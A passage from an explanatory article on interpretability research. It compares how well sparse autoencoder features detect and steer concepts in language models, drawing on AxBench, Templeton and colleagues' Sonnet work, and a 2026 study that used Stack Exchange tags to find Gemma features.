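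The labelled features were poor detectors. Their AUROC of 0.695 was better than guessing but far worse than counting words. However, the SAEs usually contained a much better feature for the same concept. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated the training texts, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the failure at detection came from the labels. Wu and colleagues also attribute the failure partly to automatic labels, which they note tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

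Choosing features this way slightly lowered the steering score. A feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model write about it. Steering with the difference between averages worked somewhat better than steering with SAE features, but far worse than prompting. It had done worse than features in Templeton and colleagues' small comparison, but they had started with features that already steered Sonnet successfully and had used only one or two examples for the averages.

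Prompting is also a hard standard to meet, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A poor steering score doesn't mean the feature's label is wrong, since the model may represent a concept with several features that normally fire together.

In 2026, *Steering LLMs?* partly answered AxBench by replacing the automatic labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. It looked for Gemma features that fired often on posts with a particular tag and rarely on others. It discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. These features steered the model almost as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

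This is good evidence that Gemma's SAEs contain features that are much better for steering than AxBench suggested. But the method keeps only the best 50 matches, after screening them for their likely effect on the output, which is close to how researchers find showcased features. This selection doesn't raise the average for the other features. The method also needs a large collection of posts that people have already tagged, while much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find concepts without labelled data.
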